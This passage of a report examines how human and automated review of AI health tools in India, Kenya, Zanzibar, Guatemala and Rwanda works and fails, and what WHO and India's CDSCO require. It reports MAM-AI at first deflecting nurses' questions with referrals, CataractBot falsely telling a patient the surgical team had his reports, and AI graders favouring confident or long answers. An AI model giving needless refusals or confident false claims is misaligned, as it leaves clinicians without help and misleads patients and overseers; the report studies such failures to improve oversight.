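A reviewer who can keep up on average may still leave people waiting, because questions arrive unevenly. In a simple model with one reviewer, random arrivals and handling times that vary at random:

average turnaround = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

Turnaround includes both the wait and the time spent on the question. As an illustration, suppose a reviewer can handle 20 questions an hour:

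| Questions arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average turnaround |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |

Going from 15 to 19 questions an hour adds about a quarter to the workload but makes the average turnaround five times as long. At 20 or more, the backlog keeps growing. Trying to keep an expensive expert constantly busy will therefore make users wait a long time.

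If automated checks cleared 70% of the 19 questions that arrive each hour, the reviewer would get 5.7 an hour and the average turnaround would fall to about 4 minutes. With a second reviewer taking half the questions instead, it would be about 6 minutes. Automated clearance is slightly faster in this example and probably much cheaper, but it would leave about 13 of the 19 questions without human review.

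The formula assumes that the reviewer is always available. CataractBot's reviewers received only about 11 replies a day between them, so other work slowed them down rather than a long queue. ASHABot's nurse-midwives often chose not to answer. Paying someone to review questions at set hours would probably help both services more than reducing the number of questions.

The formula is more relevant to PROMPTS. If nurses receive 30% of 12,000 daily questions, they get an average of 150 an hour. If each nurse answers 20 an hour, at least eight would have to be on duty day and night, which a dozen people could not manage. Either the nurses work faster than that, or the software answers more than 70% of questions.

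### Sorting questions by risk

In routing by risk, automated checks approve simple answers and send doubtful ones to clinicians. For example, a question about drinking tea during pregnancy can get an immediate answer, while a report of heavy bleeding goes to a nurse. Handling most questions automatically is safe only if the software can identify the ones that need a person.

Noora Health, a nonprofit working in India, receives more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborns. AI sorts the questions, and nurses answer them. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia et al., 2026) compares two ways of flagging emergencies. The original system gave an LLM a list of danger signs and asked it to decide whether a message described an emergency. In the new system, an LLM only identifies the symptoms and circumstances,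 and fixed rules written by clinicians determine whether they amount to an emergency. For example, reduced movement of the baby counts as an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first.

The researchers tested both systems on 427 real messages, which clinicians had classified. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Original system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies flagged, out of 147 | 83 (56.5%) | 119 (81.0%) |
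| Emergencies missed | 64 | 28 |
| False alarms, out of 280 | 44 | 73 |

The clinicians' rules account for most of the improvement, since an LLM that was given the rules directly and made the decision itself flagged 83.7% of emergencies. The new system's advantage is that staff can see why it made a mistake. For example, it missed one pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the relevant rule applied only to women enrolled as having a high-risk pregnancy. Clinicians can widen such a rule themselves without changing the LLM's instructions.

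Since June 2026, the new system has sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them. Clinicians have added 48 rules. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms, compared with 38% in the test. The rate may be lower because everyday messages are easier to classify than the test messages, or because busy nurses left some wrong flags uncorrected. Jagga and colleagues consider the nurses' labels less reliable than the clinicians', although two clinicians agreed on only 83% of the test messages.

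Many Indians type their own languages in Roman letters, which makes some messages harder to sort. *Script Gap* (2025), a study of messages about mothers' and newborns' health that Jagga and colleagues cite, found that this could lower an LLM's F1 score by up to 24 points. The F1 score combines the share of emergencies caught with the share of flags that are correct. Noora Health's system translates every message into English first, which can introduce errors.

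At Noora Health, a nurse eventually reads any emergency the system missed, though perhaps too late. No nurse does this for MATRI, another Indian maternal-health chatbot, which answers users itself. If its checks detect a risk, it sends advice that experts wrote in advance, such as to seek emergency care. Otherwise, an LLM writes the answer. In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbot on 450 messages in three languages, 270 of which described someone who needed care. The chatbot treated 31 of these as routine, missing 3% of immediate emergencies and 20% of cases that needed care the same day.

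MATRI's second automated check, which examines the LLM's answer before the user sees it, produced 160 of the 263 escalations. Without it, MATRI would have missed far more people who needed care. Automated checks cost little to add, but they still missed more than one in ten of these people.

### Wrong answers that nobody reviews

Routing by risk, like any form of escalation, fails when nothing seems doubtful, such as when the AI confidently gives a wrong answer to a question that looks routine.

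In the CataractBot deployment, a patient sent the one-word message "Reports?" CataractBot replied that the surgical team already had the patient's test reports, although it had no access to patients' records. Hospital staff had a chance to correct this because they checked every type of answer. Under ASHABot's rule, the reply would have gone unchecked because it did not indicate that the AI lacked an answer.

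Before the field study, Khushi Baby's staff and others tested ASHABot with 374 questions. It answered 299 and got nine of those (3%) wrong. Three of the errors occurred because government documents were inconsistent, for example in the doses they gave. The team corrected the errors it found. If the same rate had applied in the field, about 40 of the 1,348 answers ASHABot gave on its own would have been wrong, and none of them would have gone to a nurse-midwife.

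The ASHAs might not have noticed. They had been told that ASHABot could be wrong and often tested it at first, but they gradually stopped checking its answers. When ASHABot and a nurse-midwife disagreed, the ASHAs tended to believe ASHABot, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry.

Even a low error rate matters in a large service. If PROMPTS answers 70% of 12,000 daily questions alone, it sends women 8,400 answers a day that no nurse has seen. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, 84 of those answers would be wrong.

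Checking only escalated cases cannot reveal emergencies that a chatbot failed to escalate. Jha and colleagues had experts review all 17 escalations among 781 real questions to MATRI, and the experts agreed with 15. This shows that MATRI seldom escalated unnecessarily, but not how many emergencies it missed among the other 764 questions. The experts also reviewed 59 ordinary answers. Even if those were a random sample and none missed an emergency, up to 5% of the 764, or about 38, could have missed one. AI4D's claim that 90% of high-risk cases flagged by PROMPTS receive timely hospital care also leaves out cases that PROMPTS did not flag.

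One option is to have a second AI grade every answer. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) recommends AI graders where human review is too slow, preferably using a different family of models and comparing the grades with experts' judgements. That comparison is important because AI grades can differ from experts' judgements. An early version of Jha and colleagues' AI grader agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time, partly because it penalised answers that expressed uncertainty. A grader with that fault could give a wrong answer a higher score than a correct one because the wrong answer was worded more confidently.

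A grader can also send an answer back for revision. *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 900 deliberately difficult questions, with two AI graders that could request up to five versions of each answer. Eventually, 94% of one LLM's answers passed, as did 92% of another's. A service could send the remaining 6–8% to a clinician. But the same graders guided the revisions and judged the final answers, so any mistakes they could not recognise would have passed. The passing standard also allowed little beyond general wellness advice, which would not help an ASHA who needs to know a dose.

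A service that routes questions by risk therefore also needs clinicians to audit a random sample of the answers its software has cleared. Checking 1% of PROMPTS's 8,400 daily automatic answers would mean reading 84 a day, which would take a nurse about four hours at three minutes each. If 1% of the answers were wrong, a careful nurse would find about six mistakes a week.

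## AI tools for midwives, newborn nurses and village health workers

A nurse treating a sick newborn may have no doctor on site and no time to wait for an expert to check an AI tool's advice. Developers have tried to compensate for the lack of a doctor by tying the advice to a national protocol, linking each answer to its source, sending images to distant specialists and setting rules for when to refer a patient.

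Workers with less training may also be less inclined to question the software. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, the Nigerian study of ChatGPT, 36 health workers rated on a five-point scale whether they had sometimes disagreed with its responses. The median rating was 2.5 for both doctors and nurses, but 1, the lowest possible, for community health extension workers. All three groups asked ChatGPT the same 15 questions, so the extension workers probably saw about as many mistakes but noticed fewer.

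### Newborn care in Bungoma, Kenya

AIFYA is a tablet tool for newborn units in Bungoma County, in rural western Kenya. A health worker enters the baby's gestational age, vital signs and symptoms, and an LLM based on GPT-4 returns a checklist for assessment, diagnosis and treatment. Each item links to a page of the national newborn protocols. The health worker must acknowledge, modify or reject every item before continuing, and the software logs the choice. Fixed rules also check whether a dose is in range for the baby's weight and warn of contraindications and danger signs.

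*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AIFYA from September 2024 to June 2025. Its abstract reports 550 cases at two public facilities, but its table lists 532 cases at three hospitals, with most cases at the county referral hospital.

The human supervisor in the title is the person using the tool. Of the 33 users who answered a survey, 11 were nurses, 9 clinical officers, 4 doctors and 9 other staff. None had used an AI or decision-support tool before. Users had to take a two-day course and score at least 80% on a test, and trained colleagues coached newcomers.

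In a separate review, two neonatologists compared AIFYA's recommendations for 118 scenarios with the national protocols, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 88 (75%) correct, 18 (15%) safe but incomplete, and 12 (10%) incorrect, meaning potentially unsafe or contrary to the protocols. The researchers had chosen the scenarios to cover common conditions and some difficult doses, so the error rate in daily use could be higher or lower.

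The software logged every change health workers made to the advice, but Kuria and colleagues do not report how many there were, and the neonatologists did not review what users did with the recommendations. The study therefore measures how often the AI was wrong but not how often health workers caught its errors. In the 2024 review of AI Consult, clinicians caught 42% of harmful answers. If health workers in this study caught the same share of incorrect recommendations, about 60 in every 1,000 recommendations would be errors they missed.

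The evidence on AIFYA's effect on care is weak. The odds that staff followed a checklist of essential newborn care rose by about 5% a month, but the study had no comparison group, and the training included a refresher on the protocols. The study was too small to measure any effect on deaths or illness. Thirty of the 33 users found AIFYA useful, and 17 named over-dependence on technology as their main concern.

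### Right page, wrong advice

The neonatologists agreed that the cited page supported the recommendation in 113 of the 118 scenarios (96%). Only five citations were wrong, so at least 7 of the 12 incorrect recommendations had a citation that they accepted. A nurse who followed one of these links would have found a genuine page on the right subject and might have trusted the incorrect advice more.

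Most of the dosing errors involved adjusting for the weight of extremely premature babies. Even when a protocol gives the right rule, the LLM can apply it wrongly to a particular baby. To catch the mistake, the nurse has to redo the calculation as well as read the cited page. A fixed dose calculator is better suited to this task than a citation, and the developers used the review's findings to improve AIFYA's calculator.

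Citations are more useful for catching invented facts and advice that contradicts the guideline, but a nurse with several sick babies may not have time to check them. If each link takes half a minute, checking a ten-item checklist takes five minutes.

### Guidelines on an offline phone in Zanzibar

In Zanzibar, nurses without midwifery training to international standards provide much of the care during pregnancy and birth, often with an unreliable internet connection. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a question-answering tool for them that runs entirely on an Android device.

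The device stores 63,650 passages from 87 documents, including WHO and British guidelines, field manuals, and national standards from Tanzania and Zanzibar. When a nurse types a question, a small AI model converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software compares this list with those of the stored passages and retrieves the three closest matches. A small LLM then uses the question and these passages to write an answer with citations. On a high-end tablet, the whole process took about 43 seconds.

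Ren tested the tool on 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses, with a larger LLM grading the answers. At first, MAM-AI often just told the nurse to send the patient to a doctor. Ren rewrote its instructions so that it would treat the user as a clinician and give practical first steps before recommending referral:

| | Original instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that avoided the question | 32.7% | 3.2% |
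| Key facts included | 14% | 28% |
| Potentially harmful answers | 12.8% | 15.7% |
| Dangerous answers | 0 | 1 |

The revision doubled the useful content, but about nine more of the 312 answers were potentially harmful. A second LLM reviewed the one "dangerous" answer and classified it as standard first aid for choking. No clinician has reviewed MAM-AI's answers, and Ren does not claim the expertise to do so.

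Another LLM of similar size included more of the key facts, but Ren rejected it because it gave 11 dangerous answers under the same revised instructions. The model also recommended the antibiotic ceftriaxone for a jaundiced newborn, in whom it can lead to brain damage.

Retrieval did not improve the answers on average. With the revised instructions, the LLM included 33% of the key facts without retrieval and 28% with it. Ren kept retrieval mainly so that nurses can check the answers against a source. When Ren supplied the right passages directly, the LLM contradicted them or added unsupported claims in 3.3% of 2,989 answers.

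Ren concludes that the main weakness is how the small LLM uses the passages it receives, since the retrieval software performed nearly as well as online systems. But each answer still depends heavily on which passages are retrieved. Ren asked about the same pregnant patient twice, once describing her "severe nausea" and once using the medical term, hyperemesis gravidarum. For the first question, the software retrieved a section on treatment, and the LLM named suitable drugs. For the second, it retrieved a definition, a study exercise for students and a general passage, and the LLM said only that the patient would be given "an antiemetic", a drug against nausea. A nurse who checked the second answer's citations would find that it matched its sources, but would not learn that the device also held the more useful section on treatment.

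Ren also looked for a way to warn the nurse when the retrieved passages were poor. A warning based on how closely a passage matches the question would often be wrong. Given one relevant passage and one irrelevant one, the match score ranked the relevant passage higher only 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What nobody sees when a tool works offline

Questions stay on the device, which protects patients' privacy and lets the tool work without a connection. However, supervisors can't sample the answers, as an auditor could for a chatbot on a central server. If 40 nurses asked about the same condition and all got a vague answer, nobody would know that the collection lacked a good passage on it. If the tool showed a nurse a wrong dose, nobody could identify and phone her or him to correct it.

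Corrections are slow for the same reason. If a guideline changes, someone has to copy the new collection onto every device. Staff can install MAM-AI from a memory card where the internet is poor, but devices set up this way could keep showing an outdated dose for months.

AIFYA stores each case on the tablet and uploads it when a connection is available, so a supervisor can review it later. Staff used AIFYA offline in 35% of sessions, but Kuria and colleagues do not explain how a model based on GPT-4 gave advice without a connection. MAM-AI could also upload questions later, with patients' details removed, but nurses would lose the assurance that their questions stay on the device.

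Working offline also limits the size of the model. When Ren tested LLMs without retrieval, the on-device model gave harmful answers in about 16% of cases, compared with 6–9% for models at least roughly seven times as large, which need a server. A clinic with a fairly reliable connection might therefore be safer with an online tool, even apart from the benefit of central review.

Ren calls MAM-AI a research prototype. A planned field test with nurse-midwives in Zanzibar did not go ahead because funding was late. The setting is Swahili-speaking, but the tool works only in English because Ren withdrew a bilingual version that nobody had evaluated.

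### Ultrasound sweeps in Guatemala

In a blind sweep, an ultrasound operator moves the probe along fixed lines across the abdomen, without having to interpret the image or adjust the probe to get the right view, as ultrasound normally requires. Barrientos, Pérez and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Evaluation of an AI-Driven Telemedicine System for Prenatal Healthcare*, tested this approach with midwives from rural Guatemala who had never used ultrasound.

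In the NatalIA system, a midwife sweeps a handheld probe vertically, horizontally and along two diagonals, then uploads the video. AI selects frames that show standard views of the fetus's head, abdomen, heart, spine or thigh bone. A specialist later interprets the frames and emails the midwife the result.

Selecting frames could save specialists a lot of work. In the 90 videos used to develop the AI, only 346 of 19,407 frames (1.8%) showed a standard view, or about four of the 216 frames in an average video. Barrientos and colleagues did not measure how much time the specialists saved.

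For the field test, eight midwives had an hour of training and each performed two sweeps on a phantom, a physical model of a pregnancy at 23 weeks. The table adds up the views that the AI and the specialists identified in the recordings. The last column shows the most that the AI could have found of the specialists' views, calculated by taking the lower of the two counts for each midwife:

| View | AI | Specialists | Most the AI could have found of the specialists' views |
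|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 77 | 40 | 40 |
| Abdomen | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| Thigh bone | 56 | 37 | 33 |
| Spine | 16 | 23 | 9 |
| Heart | 18 | 38 | 17 |

The surplus head views would take up only a few seconds of a specialist's time, but the missing heart views are more serious. The AI missed at least 21 of the 38 heart views. It selected none for two of the midwives, although the specialists found six in one midwife's recordings and three in the other's.

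A specialist who receives no heart view can download the full video. If specialists had done this whenever any of the five views was missing, they would have watched only those two midwives' recordings. But this rule fails if the AI selects a normal-looking view of the heart and leaves out the frame that shows a defect. The specialist would have no reason to open the full video, so some full videos also need checking at random.

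Even if these five views were selected perfectly, they would not show the placenta, which can cause severe bleeding if it covers the cervix. A specialist who watches the whole video can still see only what the midwife's sweep reached.

The phantom had no disease and did not move, so the test cannot show how many abnormalities the system would miss in real pregnancies. In an earlier test, the best AI model classified 92.9% of frames correctly, but this figure is probably too high. The researchers seem to have added near-identical neighbouring frames before dividing the images into training and test sets, so some test images may have been near-copies of training images.

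### Questions from Rwandan villages

Rwanda has roughly 60,000 community health workers. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 of these workers to record questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, about typical patients. Nurses screened 7,143 recordings and accepted 5,609. General practitioners, senior nurses and five LLMs wrote answers.

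Six senior doctors evaluated the answers to a random sample of 524 questions. They gave each answer up to 5 points on each of 11 criteria: agreement with medical consensus, understanding of the question, knowledge, reasoning, irrelevant content, omissions, severity of possible harm, likelihood of harm, clarity, fit with local conditions, and demographic bias. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the doctors could not agree. The averages for answers in English were:

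| LLM | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2 | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B | 3.99 |

All five LLMs scored higher than the local clinicians. Gemini-2 scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron-70B's answers were unusable. The other four LLMs scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda but still did better than the clinicians. The clinicians wrote shorter answers, which scored about 4.0 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.3 to 3.4 for including everything important.

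In a similar Kenyan study, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), raters scored answers from clinicians and five LLMs without knowing who had written each one. The clinicians were doctors of the kind who usually supervise nurses in public clinics, and more than half had less than a year's experience. On the severity of possible harm, where a higher score means less harm, the clinicians averaged 3.16 and the LLMs averaged 4.29 to 4.68. A nurse who phones a doctor for a second opinion may therefore get a worse answer than an LLM would give.

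### Good answers and safe use

High average scores for written answers do not show that an LLM is safe to use in a village, because an average can hide rare but dangerous mistakes. If 95 of 100 answers scored 5 and the other five scored 1, the average would be 4.8, higher than that of any LLM in the Rwandan study.

The questions were also more complete than many that an LLM would receive in practice. Rutunda and colleagues had trained the health workers to describe each patient fully, and nurses rejected recordings that lacked enough information for a sound answer. In a village, a health worker might leave out a baby's age or a danger sign, and the LLM might not ask for it. The study also did not test whether health workers would understand the advice, follow it or recognise when it was wrong.

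*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) is a published protocol for a follow-up study that comes closer to practice. A hundred community health workers were to record 800 real consultations in two districts. GPT-4 would get an English transcript without the health worker's decision and decide whether to refer the patient. Panels of three general practitioners would judge both decisions from the transcript, then judge them again after learning how the patient had fared 5 or 14 days later.

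The second judgement is important because it can expose mistakes that are not visible in the transcript, such as failing to ask about a symptom. But the study excludes emergencies. GPT-4's output also does not affect anyone's care, so the study can show whether GPT-4 makes better referral decisions than health workers, but not whether access to GPT-4 would improve health workers' decisions. The team expected results by December 2025 but appears to have published none a year later.

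Having experts check every answer would be expensive. If each Rwandan community health worker asked one question per working day, they would ask 14.4 million questions in a year of 240 working days. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that quality control would cost over US$13 million a year, even at a tenth of what they paid their evaluators. The LLM's answers in Kinyarwanda would cost about $63,000.

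*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could check answers in place of the doctors. The best of five, Claude 4.1 Opus, gave scores equivalent to the doctors' on only 4 of the 11 criteria, and a weighted combination of LLMs did so on 5. None of the five recognised demographic bias in any answer, although the doctors sometimes did. Claude and two others favoured long answers much more strongly than the doctors did.

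Grading all 14.4 million answers with Claude, at about 12 cents each, would cost about $1.8 million. For $1.3 million, the health ministry could have doctors grade a random 1% at the full rate of $9.17 per answer. The doctors' grades would give a more trustworthy estimate of the LLM's overall quality, while Claude could catch some individual mistakes before a health worker acted on them.

### Which errors each substitute can catch

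Rwanda's community health workers already follow a national decision tree, on paper or on a phone, as a substitute for a doctor. UNICEF's *From Piles of Registers to Digital Care* gives a target of 58,567 health workers using a digital record system by the end of 2026. The tree's fixed rules are predictable, and staff can test them in advance. But Menon and colleagues caution that a closed decision tree may not cover unusual symptoms or conditions outside its scope, the cases where an LLM could help most.

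The substitutes have different blind spots:

| Substitute | Can catch | Cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol | Skipped steps, doses out of range, recorded contraindications | Conditions outside the protocol, wrong or missing entries |
| Cited source | Invented facts, advice that contradicts the guideline | A correct rule applied wrongly, if the user does not redo the reasoning; a better passage that the software did not retrieve |
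| Remote expert | Misread images, implausible diagnoses, unusual conditions | Findings that nobody recorded or sent, urgent mistakes before the expert replies |
| Referral rule | Dangerous cases with a listed warning sign, even if the diagnosis is wrong | Dangerous cases without a listed sign, harm before the patient reaches care |

Suppose an LLM recommends ceftriaxone for a dehydrated, jaundiced newborn with an infected umbilical cord. A fixed protocol can block the drug if the nurse has recorded the jaundice. A cited source helps if the page mentions the danger of giving ceftriaxone to jaundiced newborns and the nurse reads that part. A remote expert would probably object, but the baby might need treatment before the expert answers. In India, most questions ASHABot forwarded never received a consensus answer. Under a referral rule, the baby would go to hospital because of the infection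 or dehydration, but the nurse might give a first dose of ceftriaxone before the journey.

If the nurse has not noticed the jaundice, the protocol, the citation and the expert will probably all fail to stop the drug. The referral rule still works because it requires only one of the other signs. None of these four safeguards makes the nurse examine the baby more carefully, and the health workers in Kano rarely followed an LLM's suggestions to ask more questions or examine further.

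The referral rule is most useful if it does not depend on the LLM. If the LLM decides whether a danger sign is present, one misreading can lead to both the wrong treatment and a missed referral. A health worker can avoid this by going through a short checklist of danger signs before using the LLM.

Referral rules also burden families, who have to pay for the journey, and health centres, which have to see more patients. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* reports that Rwandan health workers refer some patients too late and others unnecessarily. After one group began using a phone tool with fixed screening steps, referrals fell by about 24%, according to CHW Central (2026). The workers may have treated more patients correctly at home, failed to refer some who needed a health centre, or both. The underlying study, *Implementation and evaluation of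 a community health workers led digital integrated diseases screening system* (2026), calls for close follow-up to detect patients who get worse.

Rwandan health workers already check on patients on the fifth day. That visit can reveal a wrong decision, whether it came from the health worker, the protocol or an LLM. But the visit would come too late for a newborn with a severe infection, who can die within hours.

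## What WHO and national regulators require

In most of the deployments described so far, developers, clinics and researchers decided who would check the AI. Governments can also require a check by law, but *Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings* (Al-Ganad, Al-Shahdhi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 44 studies, found that a lack of clear rules on using AI was a common problem. It also found that a lack of policies on AI errors made deployment even harder.

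The existing rules differ in legal force. Laws bind manufacturers, clinics or both. Regulators issue guidance to explain how they apply the law. WHO's recommendations are not binding until a government adopts them.

WHO has published three main texts on AI in health. Its expert group issued ethics guidance in 2021, and the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2022), published its own edition. WHO's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) lists points for regulators and developers to consider, and WHO states that it is not guidance or policy. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) covers large multimodal models, which include LLMs such as GPT-4o. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* dates the current edition of that text to 2025.

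### What WHO means by human control

WHO's ethics guidance states that "humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". It allows the amount of oversight to vary with the risk, as long as it is always "meaningful". Examples include letting clinicians decide whether to use AI for a particular decision, showing them several ranked options instead of one answer, and making sure they can override the software. WHO also accepts software in place of human readers in tuberculosis screening, so "full control" cannot require a person to look at every image.

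The group also proposed a "human warranty", under which patients, clinicians and designers agree on when people will supervise an AI tool during development and after release. A regulator or another supervisory authority would then validate the arrangement. In a tuberculosis programme, people might supervise the choice of threshold and review results after each software update.

In its 2024 guidance, WHO asks governments to require impact assessments of LLMs, which can be used to check that a human stays in the loop and that users don't rely uncritically on the output. It also wants health workers to learn how to avoid automation bias. Panels of professionals and patients, which WHO calls "human oversight colleges", would help ensure that health systems use new models appropriately.

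These are sensible aims, but they give a regulator little to measure. The expert group did not set a number for "meaningful", such as the share of errors a reviewer should catch. Penda's clinical officers had the control that the group describes, since they could reject any alert from AI Consult, but they still at least partly followed more than half of the unsafe red alerts.

### Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

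WHO's expert group asks in the ethics guidance for rigorous tests of every algorithm in the settings where people will use it. Under the 2023 text, developers should test a tool on data they did not use to build it, from patients and clinics like those it will serve. They should then study it in use, because a test on stored data can measure accuracy but not how staff will respond to the output.

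The amount of evidence should depend on the risk. WHO considers randomised trials appropriate for the highest-risk tools. For others, it suggests that developers follow patients in real clinics and compare them with a suitable group. Such studies should account for the health workers' abilities and the internet connection. At the tuberculosis clinic in Maputo, half of the diagnosed patients scored below the manufacturer's threshold, which shows why local testing matters.

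WHO's advice on LLMs is stricter, saying that clinics should not experiment with unapproved LLMs for clinical decisions outside an authorised clinical trial. Governments may also allow experiments in a regulatory "sandbox", where a developer tests a tool in real clinics under a regulator's supervision. But WHO warns that sandboxes may be suitable only in countries that already have formal rules for health products and data protection.

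WHO's recommendation would affect many pilot projects. Penda, for example, used AI Consult in ordinary care for about a year before anyone randomised clinicians to work with or without it. Under the recommendation, a clinic would need either a regulator's approval or an authorised trial to do this. That would protect patients from untested advice, but it could delay a useful tool in a country where the regulator has no procedure for approving such tools.

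Once a tool is in use, WHO expects the manufacturer to actively look for problems, not just wait for complaints. The regulator should hear about reportable incidents, and high-risk tools may need a period of especially close monitoring. If the software changes often, the manufacturer can test it at fixed intervals. WHO acknowledges that this takes significant investment, because someone has to collect new cases and establish the right answer for each.

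WHO wants governments to require independent third-party audits of LLMs in large-scale use. The auditors should publish their results, with separate figures for groups such as older people or people with disabilities. The audit of eye-screening software at Aravind would probably not qualify as independent, because employees of the software's makers co-wrote it.

### Who pays when the AI causes harm

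Several organisations may share responsibility for a wrong answer. WHO distinguishes the developer, which builds the underlying model, from the provider, which turns it into a health product, and the deployer, which puts the product into use. One organisation can have more than one role. For AI Consult, OpenAI developed the model, while Penda built the tool around it and used it in its own clinics.

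Suppose an LLM recommends a dangerous dose, a clinical officer prescribes it, and the patient suffers kidney damage. The developer could blame the clinic for misusing the model, and the clinic could blame the developer's training data. Both could argue that a regulator had approved the product. They could also blame the officer, who was supposed to catch the error.

WHO considers it wrong to leave all liability with providers, deployers and users, who had no part in building the model and may not understand its limits. It wants governments to divide liability between these groups and the developers, so that an injured patient can get compensation even if nobody can establish exactly who was at fault.

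WHO discusses several ways to compensate patients harmed by medical AI. Under strict liability, a patient would have to show that the product caused the harm but not that anyone was careless. This makes claims easier and gives companies a reason to test their products, but it might also discourage them from offering advanced tools. Another option is a no-fault fund, like those some countries use for vaccine injuries. A fund can pay quickly without a court case, but someone has to finance it, and companies have less reason to prevent harm if their contributions don't depend on their safety record.

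A third approach makes it easier to prove what caused the harm. WHO describes a European proposal that applied if a company had broken a relevant duty and the AI had probably contributed to the harm. A court could then presume that the breach caused the harm, unless the company showed otherwise. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

WHO wants health workers to tell patients when they have used an LLM's advice in a medical decision, because none of these approaches helps patients who do not know that an AI influenced their care. Disclosure takes time in a short consultation, and patients may have no practical alternative to accepting the LLM's use.

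### India's rules for medical software

In India, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO) regulates medical devices under the Drugs and Cosmetics Act of 1940 and the Medical Devices Rules of 2017. Its *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) explains how these laws apply to software. CDSCO says the document reflects current practice and is not a new legal control. But according to National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026), the circular that introduced the guidance in July advised all state licensing authorities and applicants to refer to it, so it will probably influence licensing decisions.

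Software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating a disease. CDSCO's examples include CAD software that reads chest X-rays and AI that screens for cancer. Software for general fitness, medical teaching or data storage is not covered by the rules. An electronic record system that only stores notes is therefore not a medical device, but it may become one if the developer adds a function that helps with diagnosis.

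Under this definition, an LLM tool that comments on a clinician's diagnoses and prescriptions would very probably need a licence. National Law Review reports that CDSCO also lists hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to invent facts, among the risks manufacturers should monitor their products for.

CDSCO judges a product's intended use from the manufacturer's labels, instructions, websites and advertising. If a company makes no medical claims for its general-purpose chatbot, it may not be a medical device, even if thousands of nurses use it to choose treatments. WHO quotes a regulator that drew the same distinction. The same model could therefore need a licence as part of a clinic's software but be unregulated on a nurse's own phone, where nobody audits the answers.

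Health chatbots for patients may be harder to classify. A provider could claim that a chatbot is educational if it only repeats general advice. But software that determines whether a pregnant woman's message describes an emergency, as Noora Health's does, performs triage, which CDSCO lists as a medical purpose.

As of January 2026, India required licences and clinical validation for AI diagnostic software, according to *AI health software now mandates government licence and clinical trials* (Gopal, 2026). CDSCO had placed tools for detecting certain conditions in Class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, according to *India Tightens Rules on AI Health Software; Licences Now Required* (Kaur, 2026).

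### A higher risk class where no specialist is available

For software that works independently of other medical equipment, CDSCO bases the risk class on how serious the patient's condition is and how people will use the output. Class A is for the lowest risk and Class D for the highest:

| Patient's condition | Output leads directly to treatment or diagnosis | Output guides the next test or treatment | Output only informs |
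|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | D | C | B |
| Serious | C | B | A |
| Non-serious | B | A | A |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death or long-term disability. Treatment for a serious condition matters but is less urgent, so CDSCO reasons that the user has a chance to detect a wrong recommendation.

Under the guidance, CDSCO may treat a serious condition as critical if people without clinical training will use the software without support from specialised professionals, which would raise the software's class by one step.

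An app intended to help nurses decide whether a moderately ill child needs a blood test falls into Class B because it guides the next step in a serious condition. CDSCO may put the same app in Class C if the intended users are Accredited Social Health Activists, who have no medical qualification, and no doctor supports them. The manufacturer's quality system would then have to be appropriate to Class C.

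This approach reflects the greater danger that the same software can pose where nobody nearby can correct it. But a higher risk class does not make a doctor available in the village, and CDSCO writes only that it "may" apply the rule. The class also depends on which users the manufacturer names, so a company could name only doctors and nurses. Community health workers might still use the app, even though it had not received the extra scrutiny that the rule should provide.

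CDSCO's reasoning about time is also doubtful for some diseases. Diabetic retinopathy usually develops over years, but a technician who cannot read a retinal photograph will not detect the software's mistake however long the disease takes. The extra time helps only if the technician can consult someone who can read the photograph.

### What Indian manufacturers must show and monitor

Indian rules do not require a person to approve every output. One of CDSCO's examples of regulated software controls an insulin pump, which delivers a calculated dose directly. CDSCO asks manufacturers to describe the software's role, its intended users and where they will use it, rather than setting one level of human involvement for all products. National Law Review reports that applicants should also state how autonomously the software works.

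The manufacturer must evaluate the software in relevant populations and health facilities. If a company trained or tested its model abroad, CDSCO may ask it to explain why the results apply to India and to add a test on representative Indian patients. This is close to WHO's advice on local testing, although CDSCO can decide case by case whether to ask for a local test.

Manufacturers must also have written procedures for monitoring performance after release. These should cover drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or clinical practice change. Manufacturers must test any modification that may affect safety or clinical performance and get regulatory approval for it. This could include an update that shifts the scores of tuberculosis software, as one update to INSIGHT CXR did.

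Some AI products change too often for the manufacturer to file a new application each time. India's CDSCO allows an algorithm change protocol, a plan in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The regulator can review the plan once, but it has to trust the company to follow the plan or find the staff to check.

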